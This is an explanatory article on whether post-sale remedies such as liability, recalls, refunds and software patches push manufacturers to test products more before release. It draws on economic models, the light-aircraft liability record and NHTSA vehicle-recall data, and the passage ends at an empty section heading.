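# Do recalls, refunds and lawsuits after sale lead manufacturers to test more before release?

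## What after-the-fact remedies are and how their effect on testing is measured

An after-the-fact remedy is anything a manufacturer must do or pay once its product is in use: repair it, recall it, refund the price, patch the software, or pay damages to the people it hurt. Pre-release testing is the work a manufacturer does before sale to find and remove defects. A firm that expects to pay for defects later has a reason to look for them sooner, and this is part of the case for holding manufacturers liable. Remedies often change the products a manufacturer sells afterwards, but researchers rarely observe testing itself. Most of the evidence concerns accidents, defects and product launches, and any effect on testing has to be inferred from it.

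### The main remedies

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm caused by a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*). In a manufacturing defect, one unit differs from the intended design. In a design defect, every unit has the same fault, and a safer design was available at reasonable cost. In a warning defect, the maker failed to tell users about a risk.

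Courts apply two main standards. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it did not. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, illustrate strict liability with a consumer who found a mouse in a bottle of soft drink. The bottler owes damages however good its inspections were. Their example of negligence is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a moderate rear-end collision, where the dispute is over the design of the whole model. The distinction is less clear in practice. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, point to a large legal literature in which scholars argue that claims about design and warnings are in substance negligence claims.

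Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, shows that in theory a negligence rule gives sellers the same reason to invest in safety as strict liability does, provided courts define the rule properly and enforce it perfectly. Each dollar a seller saves by falling short of the standard then costs more than a dollar in expected damages. Enforcement is difficult, however, because an injured buyer who must prove that a complicated product should have been made differently may give up before filing suit, and some careless manufacturers then escape liability.

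The remaining remedies do not depend on an injury. In a recall, the manufacturer repairs, replaces or withdraws products already sold. A refund returns the price to a dissatisfied buyer. Lemon laws, for instance, entitle buyers to a refund or a replacement when repeated repairs cannot fix a new vehicle. A patch is a software change that fixes a defect after release.

| Remedy | Who sets it in motion | What the maker pays for | When |
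|---|---|---|---|
| Damages, strict liability | An injured person who shows that a defect caused the harm | Compensation and legal costs | After an injury, sometimes decades after sale |
| Damages, negligence | An injured person who also shows a lack of reasonable care | Compensation and legal costs | After an injury, sometimes decades after sale |
| Recall | The maker, or a regulator with power to order one | Repair, replacement or withdrawal of all affected units | Once a defect comes to light, perhaps before anyone is hurt |
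| Refund or replacement | The buyer, under a warranty or a statute | The price, or a new unit | Usually early in the product's life |
| Patch | The maker, often after a user or researcher reports a flaw | Engineers' time; users bear the trouble of installing it | Any time after release |

Manufacturers do not always bear the full cost of liability, because insurance spreads it. If a firm's premium does not depend on how dangerous its products are, the firm loses much of the reward for making them safer. Geistfeld cites a US Commerce Department study that found such premiums were the norm in the 1970s. However, firms were already taking on more of the risk themselves. Geistfeld reports an estimate by the legal scholar George Priest that self-insurance rose from 4.9% of firms' total liability costs in 1970 to 51.7% in 1979.

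### Approval before sale, and preemption

Instead of relying on remedies after sale, a regulator can require approval before sale and demand tests directly, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with clinical trials for new drugs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each type of aircraft, and its rules also require makers to set up inspection, quality-control and testing systems. A remedy does not require tests, but it makes the maker pay for failures and leaves it to decide whether testing is the cheapest way to avoid that expense. Many products are subject to both requirements before sale and remedies after it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator of household goods, sets safety standards and can also order recalls.

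Federal approval of a product may also bar lawsuits over it, because American product suits rest mostly on state law, which federal law displaces under a rule called preemption. The Supreme Court extended the rule's reach on June 25, 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, reports that the justices ruled seven to two that nobody can sue under state law over a missing cancer warning when the Environmental Protection Agency has registered the pesticide and approved its label without one. The law firm Dechert reads the opinion as applying to other products under similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the dissenting justices warned that makers may now have less reason to seek a label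 change when new evidence of risk emerges.

That warning is a prediction about how firms behave once a remedy disappears. Researchers can use preemption to check such predictions because it bars lawsuits over some products but not others, though they still need an outcome to measure.

### What researchers measure instead of testing

Few firms publish what they spend on testing, and outsiders cannot easily work it out. The economists Daughety and Reinganum model this problem as a case in which neither the buyer before purchase nor a court afterwards can verify how much care a firm took. The cost of liability can also be hard to establish, even within the industry. When General Aviation News, in *The bottom line* (2005), asked what product liability added to the price of an aeroplane, the manufacturers' trade association had no figure and was looking for one.

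A manufacturer's engineering budget also doesn't show how much it tests, because the budget can include work on lawsuits. In *Overview and Perspectives*, the introduction to a National Academy of Engineering volume, Jones and Hunziker (1994) cite an engineer in the light-aircraft industry who estimated that documents for lawsuits took up 20% of staff time in some cases. Liability had raised engineering costs there, apparently without leading to any more tests.

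Researchers therefore use proxies. The most common is the accident or injury rate, which measures what people ultimately care about but also changes with technology, the mix of products in use and users' habits. Priest compared the growth of product litigation in the 1970s and 1980s with accident rates and found no discernible effect on those rates. Geistfeld objects that the figures do not separate accidents involving defective products from the rest. If people grow richer and buy more products, injuries can rise even as the share of products that are defective falls.

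Measures of liability can be as rough as measures of safety. John Graham looked for an effect of product liability on American motor-vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found essentially none. He measured liability by counting reported court cases about crashworthiness, meaning how well a car protects its occupants. But most lawsuits settle before trial, as Geistfeld points out, so if a rule frightened every manufacturer into settling, this count would wrongly indicate that there was no liability.

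Defect reports and complaints reflect the manufacturer's own work more directly, since a reported defect is often one that testing missed. But their number also depends on how many units are in use, how much publicity a problem gets and how easy it is to complain. A manufacturer can also reduce defects without more testing, by simplifying a design or buying better parts.

Later recalls are harder to interpret. A manufacturer may have few recalls because it tests thoroughly or because it is reluctant to admit faults, and many because its products are bad or because the regulator is alert.

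Applications to a regulator for new products show when manufacturers decide to launch. If applications fall after liability rises, manufacturers may be holding products back for longer tests, or they may have abandoned those products. Patents track invention, including that of safer designs, but a firm has little reason to patent the discovery that an existing design works.

Researchers also ask firms directly. George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed officials at nine large manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* and concluded that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though the signal it sent was often vague. A 1987 survey of 101 senior executives by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, which Geistfeld considers the most reliable of its kind, found that over half of the companies had added safety features because of liability and about 20% had decided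 against introducing new products. These answers are about designs and product lines rather than testing. Jones and Hunziker list testing among the activities that liability affects, but they describe their contributors' accounts as anecdotal. They also note that two business surveys a year apart reached opposite conclusions about how much liability mattered to firms.

Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the accident studies for light aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines and concluded that liability had at most a small effect on safety, because buyers and regulators already press makers of widely sold products to be careful. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the proxies are very rough and that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. Their best point is that the studies track a shift from negligence towards strict liability, so they measure at most what the stricter rule added. None of the studies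 covers a market in which injured buyers cannot sue. This point seems right, and it means that a finding of "no effect" can show only that the stricter rule added nothing, but it is not evidence that liability works.

### The warning from light aircraft

Accident rates can change independently of what manufacturers do, as the record of light aircraft shows. Liability costs for American makers of these planes rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had already been falling for years, and it kept falling, but more slowly. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin, two analysts whom Polinsky and Shavell cite, concluded that heavier liability had not made flying safer.

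Liability may not have led aircraft makers to test more, but the accident rate is a poor way to tell, because it covers every plane in the air, and most of those planes were old. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that rising liability expenses cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, so owners kept flying their old planes. It estimates that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% during 1981–2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The accident rate might therefore have risen even if a maker had doubled its testing of each new model.

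How much lawsuits contributed to the sales collapse is disputed. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) lists rival explanations: an oil shock, a recession, a glut of cheap used planes and the loss of tax breaks for buyers. Shipments dropped sharply from 1980, several years before liability insurance became expensive. If those other factors caused much of the collapse, liability is less to blame for the old fleet than Nelson and Drews claim, though the difficulty with the accident rate would remain.

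Congress then removed much of the liability through the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred product-liability suits against makers of aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. The act immediately applied to about two thirds of the fleet. The 18 years run from delivery to the first purchaser, and a replacement part has its own 18-year period. AVweb's *GARA* lists exceptions, including cases where the maker knowingly concealed facts from the FAA and claims by people injured on the ground.

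Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Accidents became about 13.6% less likely once the maker was no longer liable, according to Tabarrok's summary of the paper on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

The reasoning behind the study is easiest to see in the model that Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in the working version of *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, start from. An accident causes a loss L. Its probability p falls with the owner's care, e, and with the maker's investment in safety, q. The law makes the maker bear a share s of the loss. Each side then keeps its own costs as low as it can:

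- the owner chooses e to minimise p(e, q) × (1 − s)L plus the cost of care;
- the maker chooses q to minimise p(e, q) × sL plus the cost of safety investment.

When the maker's share of accident losses (s) falls, the owner has more to lose and takes more care (e), while the maker has less to lose and invests less in safety (q). Accidents may go up or down, and after an ordinary change in the law it is hard to tell how much each side contributed. The 1994 act, however, cut s to zero for aircraft whose makers had fixed q at least 18 years earlier, so any change in accidents that followed had to come mainly from e.

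They linked the federal aircraft registry to accident records for 1982–2003 and drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft. They compared how accident risk changed after 1994 for planes over 18 and for younger ones, allowing for model, year of manufacture, calendar year and the gradual effect of age. In the working version, the estimated fall in risk is about 11%. A separate test on planes that turned 18 after the act gave almost the same figure, and a test that treated 1987 as the year of the act showed no fall. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes also showed a fall, but it was not statistically significant.

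Owners and pilots had begun retiring old aircraft sooner and flying far less at night. Data on seat belts and inspections exist only for planes that crashed, and careful pilots crash less, so the sample is not representative. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, which come closest to a random sample. In that group, more planes had passed a recent inspection, and more pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

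The study works because the manufacturers had already made their choices about the old planes, including how much to test them before release. Its findings therefore do not show that liability makes products more dangerous, or that makers test just as much without it. The act did change the outlook for new models, whose makers could now expect 18 years of exposure instead of an indefinite one. Whether they tested those models any less cannot be determined from the accident records of old planes.

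## Why the prospect of a remedy can raise or lower testing

Economists treat a manufacturer's decision about how much to test as a problem of cost. Testing costs money now but makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay for a defect later. A firm that wants to minimize its total costs therefore tests until the last dollar spent on testing reduces its expected loss (the cost of a defect multiplied by its probability) by one dollar.

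The legal reference site FindLaw describes a simple version of the model in which each extra dollar spent on safety reduces the risk of injury by less than the dollar before it. Past a certain level, extra spending costs the firm more than it saves, and that level is higher when an injury costs the firm more. A remedy after sale can raise the firm's loss from a defect, because the firm has to pay for the remedy, or lower that loss by preventing harm for which the firm would owe damages.

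### A worked example

Suppose a test costs $3m and cuts the chance of a defect from 20% to 5%. A defect does $50m of harm, and the firm must pay for all of it. If nobody can repair the product once it is in use, the test reduces the firm's expected loss by $7.5m (15% of $50m), so the firm runs it.

Now suppose the firm can recall the product for $10m, and the recall prevents 90% of the harm. A defect then costs the firm $15m, with $10m going to the recall and $5m to damages for the remaining harm. The test saves 15% of $15m, or $2.25m, which is less than its price, so the firm skips it.

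Skipping the test can be the right choice for society as well as for the firm. Without the test, the expected cost of a defect is 20% of $15m, or $3m. With the test, it falls to 5% of $15m, or $0.75m, but the test itself costs $3m, so the total is $3.75m. Because the firm pays for the whole recall and all the harm, its costs are also society's costs, and running the test would leave society $750,000 worse off.

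Users are also better off than when no recall was possible. Without a recall, expected harm was 5% of $50m, or $2.5m. With a recall and no test, it is 20% of $5m, or $1m. Defects are four times as common, but expected harm is less than half as large. A researcher would therefore conclude that safety had got worse if they counted defects, but better if they counted injuries.

Manufacturers can also learn some things more cheaply once a product is in use. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model an activity that someone can try out at a cost before introducing it. After introducing it, they keep learning about it and withdraw it if enough bad news arrives. The option to withdraw makes it less risky to launch with some questions unanswered.

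The argument for skipping the test fails if the firm does not bear the full cost of the recall. Suppose owners lose $6m worth of time returning the product and the firm does not compensate them. A defect then costs society $21m, and the test is worth $3.15m, slightly more than its price. The firm still bears only $15m of that cost, so it skips the test. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2014) finds this distortion in a model of software, where a fully liable vendor invests too little in security before release and too much afterwards because it ignores its users' costs of taking precautions.

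If the recall prevents only 10% of the harm, it costs $10m and saves $5m, so the firm does not recall. A defect then costs $50m again, so the test is worth running. With these figures, a recall is worthwhile if it prevents more than 20% of the harm, but it makes the test not worth running only if it prevents more than 80%. Between 20% and 80%, the firm runs the test and also recalls the product if a defect gets through.

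If a regulator ordered the ineffective recall anyway, the defect would cost the firm $55m and the test would save $8.25m. A firm free to choose will turn down any recall that costs more than it saves, so the option of a recall can only reduce what a defect costs it. A compulsory recall can raise that cost, which gives the firm more reason to test. The threat of an audit followed by a compulsory recall works this way in a 1997 model by the economist Anthony Marino, and leads firms to design safer products where liability is imperfect.

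### How heavier liability could reduce testing

The firm in the example pays for all the harm. Chen and Hua (2012), in *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, model what happens as a firm's liability increases. The firm can invest before sale to make a low-quality product less likely, and it can remedy problems it discovers after sale. Heavier liability makes it do more after sale, so investing before sale saves it less. Chen and Hua call this the substitution effect. Heavier liability also attracts buyers, and when the firm sells more units, each improvement in quality applies to more of them (the output effect).

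Sales may not have to rise much for the output effect to matter. In the example with the effective recall, the test saves $2.25m and costs $3m. If sales rise by a third, so do the harm and the cost of the recall. A defect then costs $20m, so the test breaks even.

This works because the test costs $3m no matter how many units the firm sells. Daughety and Reinganum point out that much safety research also has a fixed cost. Developing and testing a reliable airbag costs the same whether a carmaker sells many cars or few. They cite an estimate that a new drug takes nearly 12 years and over $800m (in 2000 dollars) to develop, including 7.5 years for clinical trials and approval. But if a firm has to inspect every unit, the cost of testing rises with sales and the output effect disappears.

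Competition matters for the same reason. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, more competitors mean fewer sales for each firm, which lowers the return on a fixed investment in safety. The chance to win customers from a rival pushes investment back up only when the products are close substitutes.

Together, Chen and Hua's two effects can produce an inverted U, in which investment before sale rises and then falls as liability increases. In that case, firms invest most under moderate liability.

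The level of liability that produces the most investment is not necessarily the best one. In the working version of *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2010) find that the firm always prefers full liability, while consumers may be better off with less. Full liability tends to be best for society when consumers stand to lose a great deal from low quality. In *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, Hua and Spier (2019) describe this model as one about commitment, which suggests why a firm would want to be fully liable. Buyers can trust a firm to fix a fault if it would lose money by leaving the fault alone, so they will pay more for the product.

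The worked example cannot produce the falling half of the curve without a further assumption. If the firm pays only a share of the harm, it will pay damages rather than recall when that share is low, and recall once the share passes about 22%. But raising the share never lowers the firm's cost from a defect. Recalls only slow the growth of that cost, because the firm still pays its share of the harm that a recall fails to prevent. Higher liability will therefore never lead a firm to test less if it tests only to reduce its own costs from defects.

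Investment can fall only if testing brings the firm some other benefit that shrinks as liability grows. The obvious candidate is a higher price from buyers who can see that the product is safer. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, explicitly assumes that consumers can easily observe the manufacturer's investment in safety when they buy. The table applies this assumption to the worked example with the effective recall, holding sales constant and letting the firm charge buyers for all the harm they expect the test to spare them.

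| Share of harm the firm pays | Does the firm recall? | Value of the test to the firm if buyers cannot see it | Value of the test to the firm if buyers can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | $0 | $7.5m |
| 20% | No | $1.5m | $7.5m |
| 50% | Yes | $1.88m | $2.25m |
| 100% | Yes | $2.25m | $2.25m |

If buyers can see the test and the firm has no liability, they know that nobody will recall a defective product or compensate them for it. They will pay $7.5m more in total for a tested product, so the firm runs the $3m test. Under full liability, buyers know that the firm will recall a defective product and pay for any remaining harm, so they offer nothing extra for the test. The test would then save the firm only $2.25m on defects, so the firm drops it. Liability reduces testing in this case, but it also leads to a recall that makes everyone better off overall.

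Spier reaches the same ranking in a more general model. The manufacturer invests most in safety when it has no liability, less under strict liability, and least under a duty to warn, which makes it pay only if it failed to issue a warning that was worth its cost. Buyers who expect a warning can stop using a dangerous product, so they demand less safety at the outset. Society as a whole is best off under the duty to warn and worst off under no liability.

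A similar effect can arise with faults that injure nobody. Coleff (2020), in *Can consumer complaints reduce product reliability?*, models a monopolist whose customers are entitled to a replacement if the product fails. Some customers complain and get one, while others find complaining too much trouble and throw the product away. For example, if an appliance is worth $100 to its owner and costs $40 to replace, a fault costs $100 when the owner scraps the appliance and $40 when the owner complains. The average cost of a fault is then $70 if half of owners complain and $40 if all do. Making complaints easier therefore reduces the value of preventing faults, and under some conditions the firm makes a less reliable product.

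In Coleff's model, profit and welfare can both rise even as reliability falls. The effect again depends on buyers considering reliability when they decide how much they are willing to pay. If making it easier to complain does little to raise that amount, the extra cost of replacements may lead the firm to improve reliability instead.

How often buyers can observe testing therefore matters. They can look up a brand's record or see whether a car has airbags, but they rarely know how long a product was tested. Daughety and Reinganum show that when buyers cannot see how careful a firm is, the price is the same whatever the firm does. Without liability, the firm takes the least care it can, and buyers come to expect this. Strict liability gives it a reason to take more care. This seems to describe most pre-release testing better than Spier's assumption does, and it supports the ordinary view that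 firms test more when they have to pay for harm.

A firm may invest too little in safety even when buyers can see how safe its product is. Hua and Spier show that a firm with market power designs its product for the customer who is only just willing to buy. For a table saw, that customer is the occasional user, who gets less from the saw than a daily user and is also less exposed to accidents. Because occasional users have little reason to pay for a safer saw, the firm underinvests in safety and avoids promising compensation in its contracts. In that situation, legal liability makes the product safer.

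### When liability discourages recalls

So far the firm has recalled its product whenever the recall cost less than the harm it prevented. Ben-Shahar (2005) argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* that liability can prevent such recalls. A recall limits future harm, but it also looks like an admission of fault. It attracts lawyers and prompts claims from earlier users who might never have sued, including some whose injuries had another cause. A manufacturer may therefore leave a dangerous product on sale longer when a recall would bring heavier liability.

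Ben-Shahar's main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999. Within a few years, studies suggested a risk to the heart, but Merck kept selling the drug with updated warnings. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when a further study substantiated the risk, and thousands of lawsuits followed. The cholesterol drug Baycol is a clearer example. According to Ben-Shahar, nobody had sued its maker, Bayer, before the recall, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the recall, there were close to 15,000 suits. These cases show that recalls can set off litigation, but they do not establish that fear of litigation delayed either recall.

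The same fear can discourage research after launch. Suppose further sales of a drug are worth $100m to patients, and early evidence suggests a 40% chance that it is harmful enough to justify a recall. If recalling it would be the right decision without more evidence, a study that could settle the matter is worth up to $60m, because it has a 60% chance of keeping a useful drug on the market. But a manufacturer that would not recall the drug even after a bad result has much less reason to pay for the study.

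The effect on testing before release can go either way. Suppose that announcing the recall described above, which costs $10m and prevents 90% of the harm, brings in $40m of extra claims from earlier users. Recalling now costs the firm $55m in all, while saying nothing costs $50m. The firm therefore stays silent, and because a defect then costs it $50m, the test is again worth running. But silence may also keep victims from suing. If the firm expects to pay less than $20m in claims when it stays silent, it will neither recall the product nor test it.

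Ben-Shahar proposes limiting liability through rules of evidence and preemption. Spier points to one such limit, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which makes a decision to recall inadmissible at trial. The rule restricts what a jury hears, but a public recall still alerts potential claimants.

Recalls can be too rare even if they provoke no lawsuits. In Spier's model, a strictly liable manufacturer discovers a risk after sale and offers to buy the product back. Suppose continued use of each unit would cause $100 of expected harm. Every owner who values it at less than $100 should give it up. But as the only buyer, the manufacturer may do better by paying $60, and owners who value the product between $60 and $100 then keep using it. The manufacturer also sometimes fails to start a worthwhile buyback because it does not count the benefit to owners who would gladly accept the offer.

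A duty to warn avoids this, since warned owners bear the risk themselves and can weigh it against the product's value. More than 30 US states have adopted some version of the duty since 1998. Applying it accurately assumes that a court knows the product's risks, how much consumers value the product and what it costs to reach them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions". The duty could also greatly weaken the incentive to test. If a $1m warning ended all liability in the worked example, the test would be worth only $150,000 to the firm, unless buyers could see that it had been done and would pay more for the product.

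Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, compares two rules for handling claims from owners who ignore a recall and finds that neither always produces more recalls. If these owners can still sue for full damages, the manufacturer gains less from a recall and may hold too few. If they lose their claims, more of them return the product, but this makes a recall more expensive and may also discourage the manufacturer from holding one.

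Refunds may change only the price if everyone foresees them. In *Product recall with symmetric uncertainty and multiunit purchases*, Marino (2021) finds that adding a mandatory refund for unsafe products under perfect strict liability raises the price but leaves profits, welfare and the allocation of goods unchanged. Through the higher price, buyers pay in advance for the money they may get back.

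### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so a firm that could not pay the full damages it may cause has too little reason to prevent large harms. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Suppose the firm in the example has only $15m of assets and no recall is possible. A defect still does $50m of harm, but the firm can lose at most $15m. The test is therefore worth at most $2.25m to the firm, so the firm skips it, although the test would save society $7.5m.

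The firm with the effective recall also faced a cost of $15m and skipped the test, but its recall prevented most of the harm. Here the harm still happens, and the victims bear $35m of it. A firm in this position has little reason to pay for a recall either, because it may lose everything it owns whether it recalls or not.

Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, is an example of how this can leave victims without a solvent defendant. In *Product liability should reward firm transparency*, Artigot, Ganuza and colleagues (2016) recount allegations that the company filled most of its implants with industrial silicone intended for mattresses. French surgeons reported that the implants ruptured at a rate of 5.5% a year, compared with an average of 1% for all implants. The company went bankrupt, some governments paid to have implants removed, and patients sued other firms involved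 in making and distributing them.

Legal limits on damages have a similar effect, because they also cap what the firm can lose. Lam notes that Steven Shavell's 1984 comparison of safety standards with liability rested on the possibility of bankruptcy and the chance that victims never sue. A requirement to test before sale applies regardless of the firm's assets. The problem of capped losses is worst for rare and very large harms. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua regard full liability as impractical for large-scale social harm from AI.

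### Reasons not to investigate a risk

The $3m test in the example lets the firm remove defects. Other tests only show how dangerous a product is, and a firm may prefer not to know. Shavell examined this choice in a 1994 paper on how firms acquire and disclose information before sale. A firm that finds its product is safe wants to tell buyers, who will pay more for it, while one that gets bad news says nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish it from firms that never investigated.

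A law that forces firms to publish their results can therefore reduce testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and informed buyers would pay $100m for it if it is safe and $60m if it is risky. If buyers think that nobody has tested it, they will pay $80m. A firm that can hide a bad result gains from testing, because it sells for $100m after a good result and $80m after a bad one. If it must publish every result, it gets $100m or $60m with equal probability, which averages $80m. It would get the same amount without a test, so it will not pay for one.

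Polinsky and Shavell extended the analysis to strict liability and found that a duty to publish test results no longer discourages testing, because buyers who receive full compensation for any harm do not care what a test shows. The firm tests if knowing the risk helps it forecast its liability costs. Under negligence, a firm that meets the legal standard of care does not pay for harm, so a duty to publish can discourage testing just as it does without liability.

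Penalties that apply only to known harms can be worse than a duty to publish. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. A regulator can act only after launch and can impose a fine only with proof of harm. When expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so an investigation can only expose the firm to fines. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown but sets fines so high that a firm with proof makes no profit. The firm does not investigate in either case.

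The regulator could restore the incentive to test by threatening to ban less dangerous products without proof, or by limiting the fines on more dangerous ones. However, these results apply to products that a firm cannot easily modify after learning of the harm. When a firm can redesign its product, finding a problem early also lets it avoid the harm and the penalty. The argument is therefore much weaker for ordinary testing, where the firm usually aims to fix the problems it finds.

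Artigot and colleagues argue that courts should also reward openness by requiring less evidence of good quality from firms that disclose more about their products. In their model, openness brings more revenue to makers of good products and less to makers of bad ones. An open firm therefore already has a commercial reason to maintain quality, so courts don't need to threaten it as heavily.

### Five conditions for remedies to raise testing

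Remedies after sale should lead a firm to test more before sale under the following conditions.

1. The firm pays for the harm. In the worked example, the test stops being worthwhile once the firm expects a defect to cost it less than $20m, whether because it would go bankrupt, because the law caps damages or because victims do not sue.

2. Victims can trace the harm to the firm's product. This was difficult with Vioxx, because heart attacks are common. Ben-Shahar cites an estimate of 7.5 extra heart attacks for every 1,000 users, at a time when about 950,000 Americans a year were victims of heart attacks from all causes. An individual patient could not easily tell whether the drug was responsible.

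3. Repair is expensive or comes too late. When the retailer Williams-Sonoma recalled a defective gas grill in 2000, it used credit-card records to reach nearly 1,000 buyers and got back all but two of the grills, before anyone was hurt. BernzOMatic had a much harder task with a $35 gas heater, which it recalled in 1987 after almost 40 people had died. Spier reports that it offered $250 for each heater returned, yet over 7,000 of the 40,000 sold were still in use years later. Testing before sale is worth far more for a product like the heater.

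4. Testing can find the defect. If the $3m test cut the chance of a defect from 20% to only 15%, it would save $2.5m even with no recall available, and the firm would skip it. Rare harms are especially hard to find. A trial with 3,000 users has about a 74% chance of missing a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

5. Test results do not themselves add to the firm's liability. Suppose a test report increases the damages whenever a tested product still turns out to be defective. With no recall available, the test is worth $4.5m more than it costs, and 5% of tested products are defective. The report would have to add $90m to the damages before the firm preferred not to test. A much smaller increase could deter a test that reveals a risk but does not help the firm to remove it.

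## Vehicle recalls

A car maker in the United States can sell a new model without a regulator approving the design first, whereas aircraft designs need approval from the FAA. The maker itself certifies that its vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, airbags and rearview cameras. If cars already sold turn out to have a dangerous fault, the maker must recall them and repair them at its own expense.

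Brands whose recalls increase tend to sell more reliable cars about a year later, but the improvement is small for a typical brand and could come from better assembly or parts as easily as from more testing. The most direct evidence about testing comes from Ford, which set a record for recalls in 2025 and says it now tests more, partly on models it already sells.

### How a recall works

Manufacturers learn about defects from warranty claims, complaints, crashes and their own tests. Once a manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal standard, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It then has 60 days to notify owners of the repair, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). If no repair is ready, it sends an interim notice first and a second one later. NHTSA's report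 to Congress, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, describes the fault behind a recall as one that "eluded quality control processes".

Large recalls often take longer to carry out. In 2021–2025, manufacturers had a repair available within two months for 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Many owners also ignore the notice. For recalls issued between 2014 and 2024, the average share of vehicles repaired ranged from 61.5% to 73.4%, depending on the year.

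These rates limit how far a recall can replace testing. In the previous section's example, the firm dropped its test only if a recall would prevent more than 80% of the harm. A recall that misses more than a quarter of the cars is unlikely to prevent that much unless the owners who respond are the ones most at risk.

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, partly to avoid fines, but the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, can also order them (FOX Business, *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*, 2025). NHTSA's statistics show that it influenced only 102 of 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, but those covered about half of the vehicles recalled. Since 2005, the recalls it influenced have averaged about 111,000 vehicles each, compared with 25,000 for the others.

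The regulator can become involved before a manufacturer announces a recall, as it did with Ford's faulty rearview cameras in 2020. Ford found warranty claims about the cameras between February and April, and a company committee took up the matter in May, according to CBS News' *Ford agrees to pay up to $165 million penalty*. NHTSA contacted Ford in July about complaints it had received. At an August meeting, Ford presented data showing high failure rates in some models, and it announced the recall on September 23.

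In August 2021, NHTSA (2021) opened an investigation into whether Ford had acted quickly enough and recalled enough vehicles. The original recall covered about 620,000 vehicles. Ford added about 24,000 more in two further recalls in 2022 and 2024, and then agreed to a civil penalty of up to $165m.

### Recall totals and over-the-air repairs

Manufacturers can now fix some recalled vehicles by sending them new software wirelessly, so the owner doesn't have to visit a dealer. The table shows how many vehicles manufacturers recalled and how many of those they could repair at least partly with such an over-the-air update. The annual figures come from NHTSA, and those for early 2026 from BizzyCar's *Quarterly Automotive Recall Report* (2026), which uses NHTSA data.

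| Period | Vehicle recalls | Vehicles recalled | Vehicles with an over-the-air repair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 987 | 28.9m | 2.0m | 7% |
| 2022 | 932 | 31.0m | 5.2m | 17% |
| 2023 | 894 | 34.8m | 2.7m | 8% |
| 2024 | 950 | 29.4m | 6.8m | 23% |
| 2025 | 891 | 29.3m | 4.4m | 15% |
| January–March 2026 | 103 | 12.2m | 5.7m | 47% |

The share varies widely because a few large recalls can make up much of a year's total. Early in 2026 Ford recalled 4.4 million vehicles, mostly pickup trucks, because their trailer lights and brakes might not work, a problem it could fix with an over-the-air update. Without that recall, the share for the quarter would have been about 17%.

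Ford recalled 12.9 million vehicles in 2025, or 45.3% of the industry total, according to BizzyCar's *Automotive Recall Alert*. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths*, counts 249 Ford recalls covering 28 million vehicles over two years. If those years are 2025 and 2026, Ford recalled about 15 million vehicles in 2026, more than in its record year of 2025, although it issued far fewer recalls.

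Over-the-air repairs weaken the incentive to test if they make recalls much cheaper. In the worked example, replacing the $10m recall with an equally effective $1m update would cut the value of the test from $2.25m to $900,000. It is easier to study in ordinary software than in cars whether companies actually release worse products when fixes are cheap.

Software repairs can also take more work than they appear to. BizzyCar, which sells recall services to dealers and so has an interest in the conclusion, reports that most over-the-air recalls still involve a dealer, a mobile technician or help for the customer with the installation. Ford's experience gives this some support. Kelley Blue Book's *Ford Just Broke the Record for Car Recalls in a Year* (2025) reports that by July 2025, Ford had issued 33 recalls that year for cars that had not received the correct software in an earlier recall.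 Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* reports that Ford has since introduced a process that lets dealers verify a patch before returning the car.

### Reliability after large recalls

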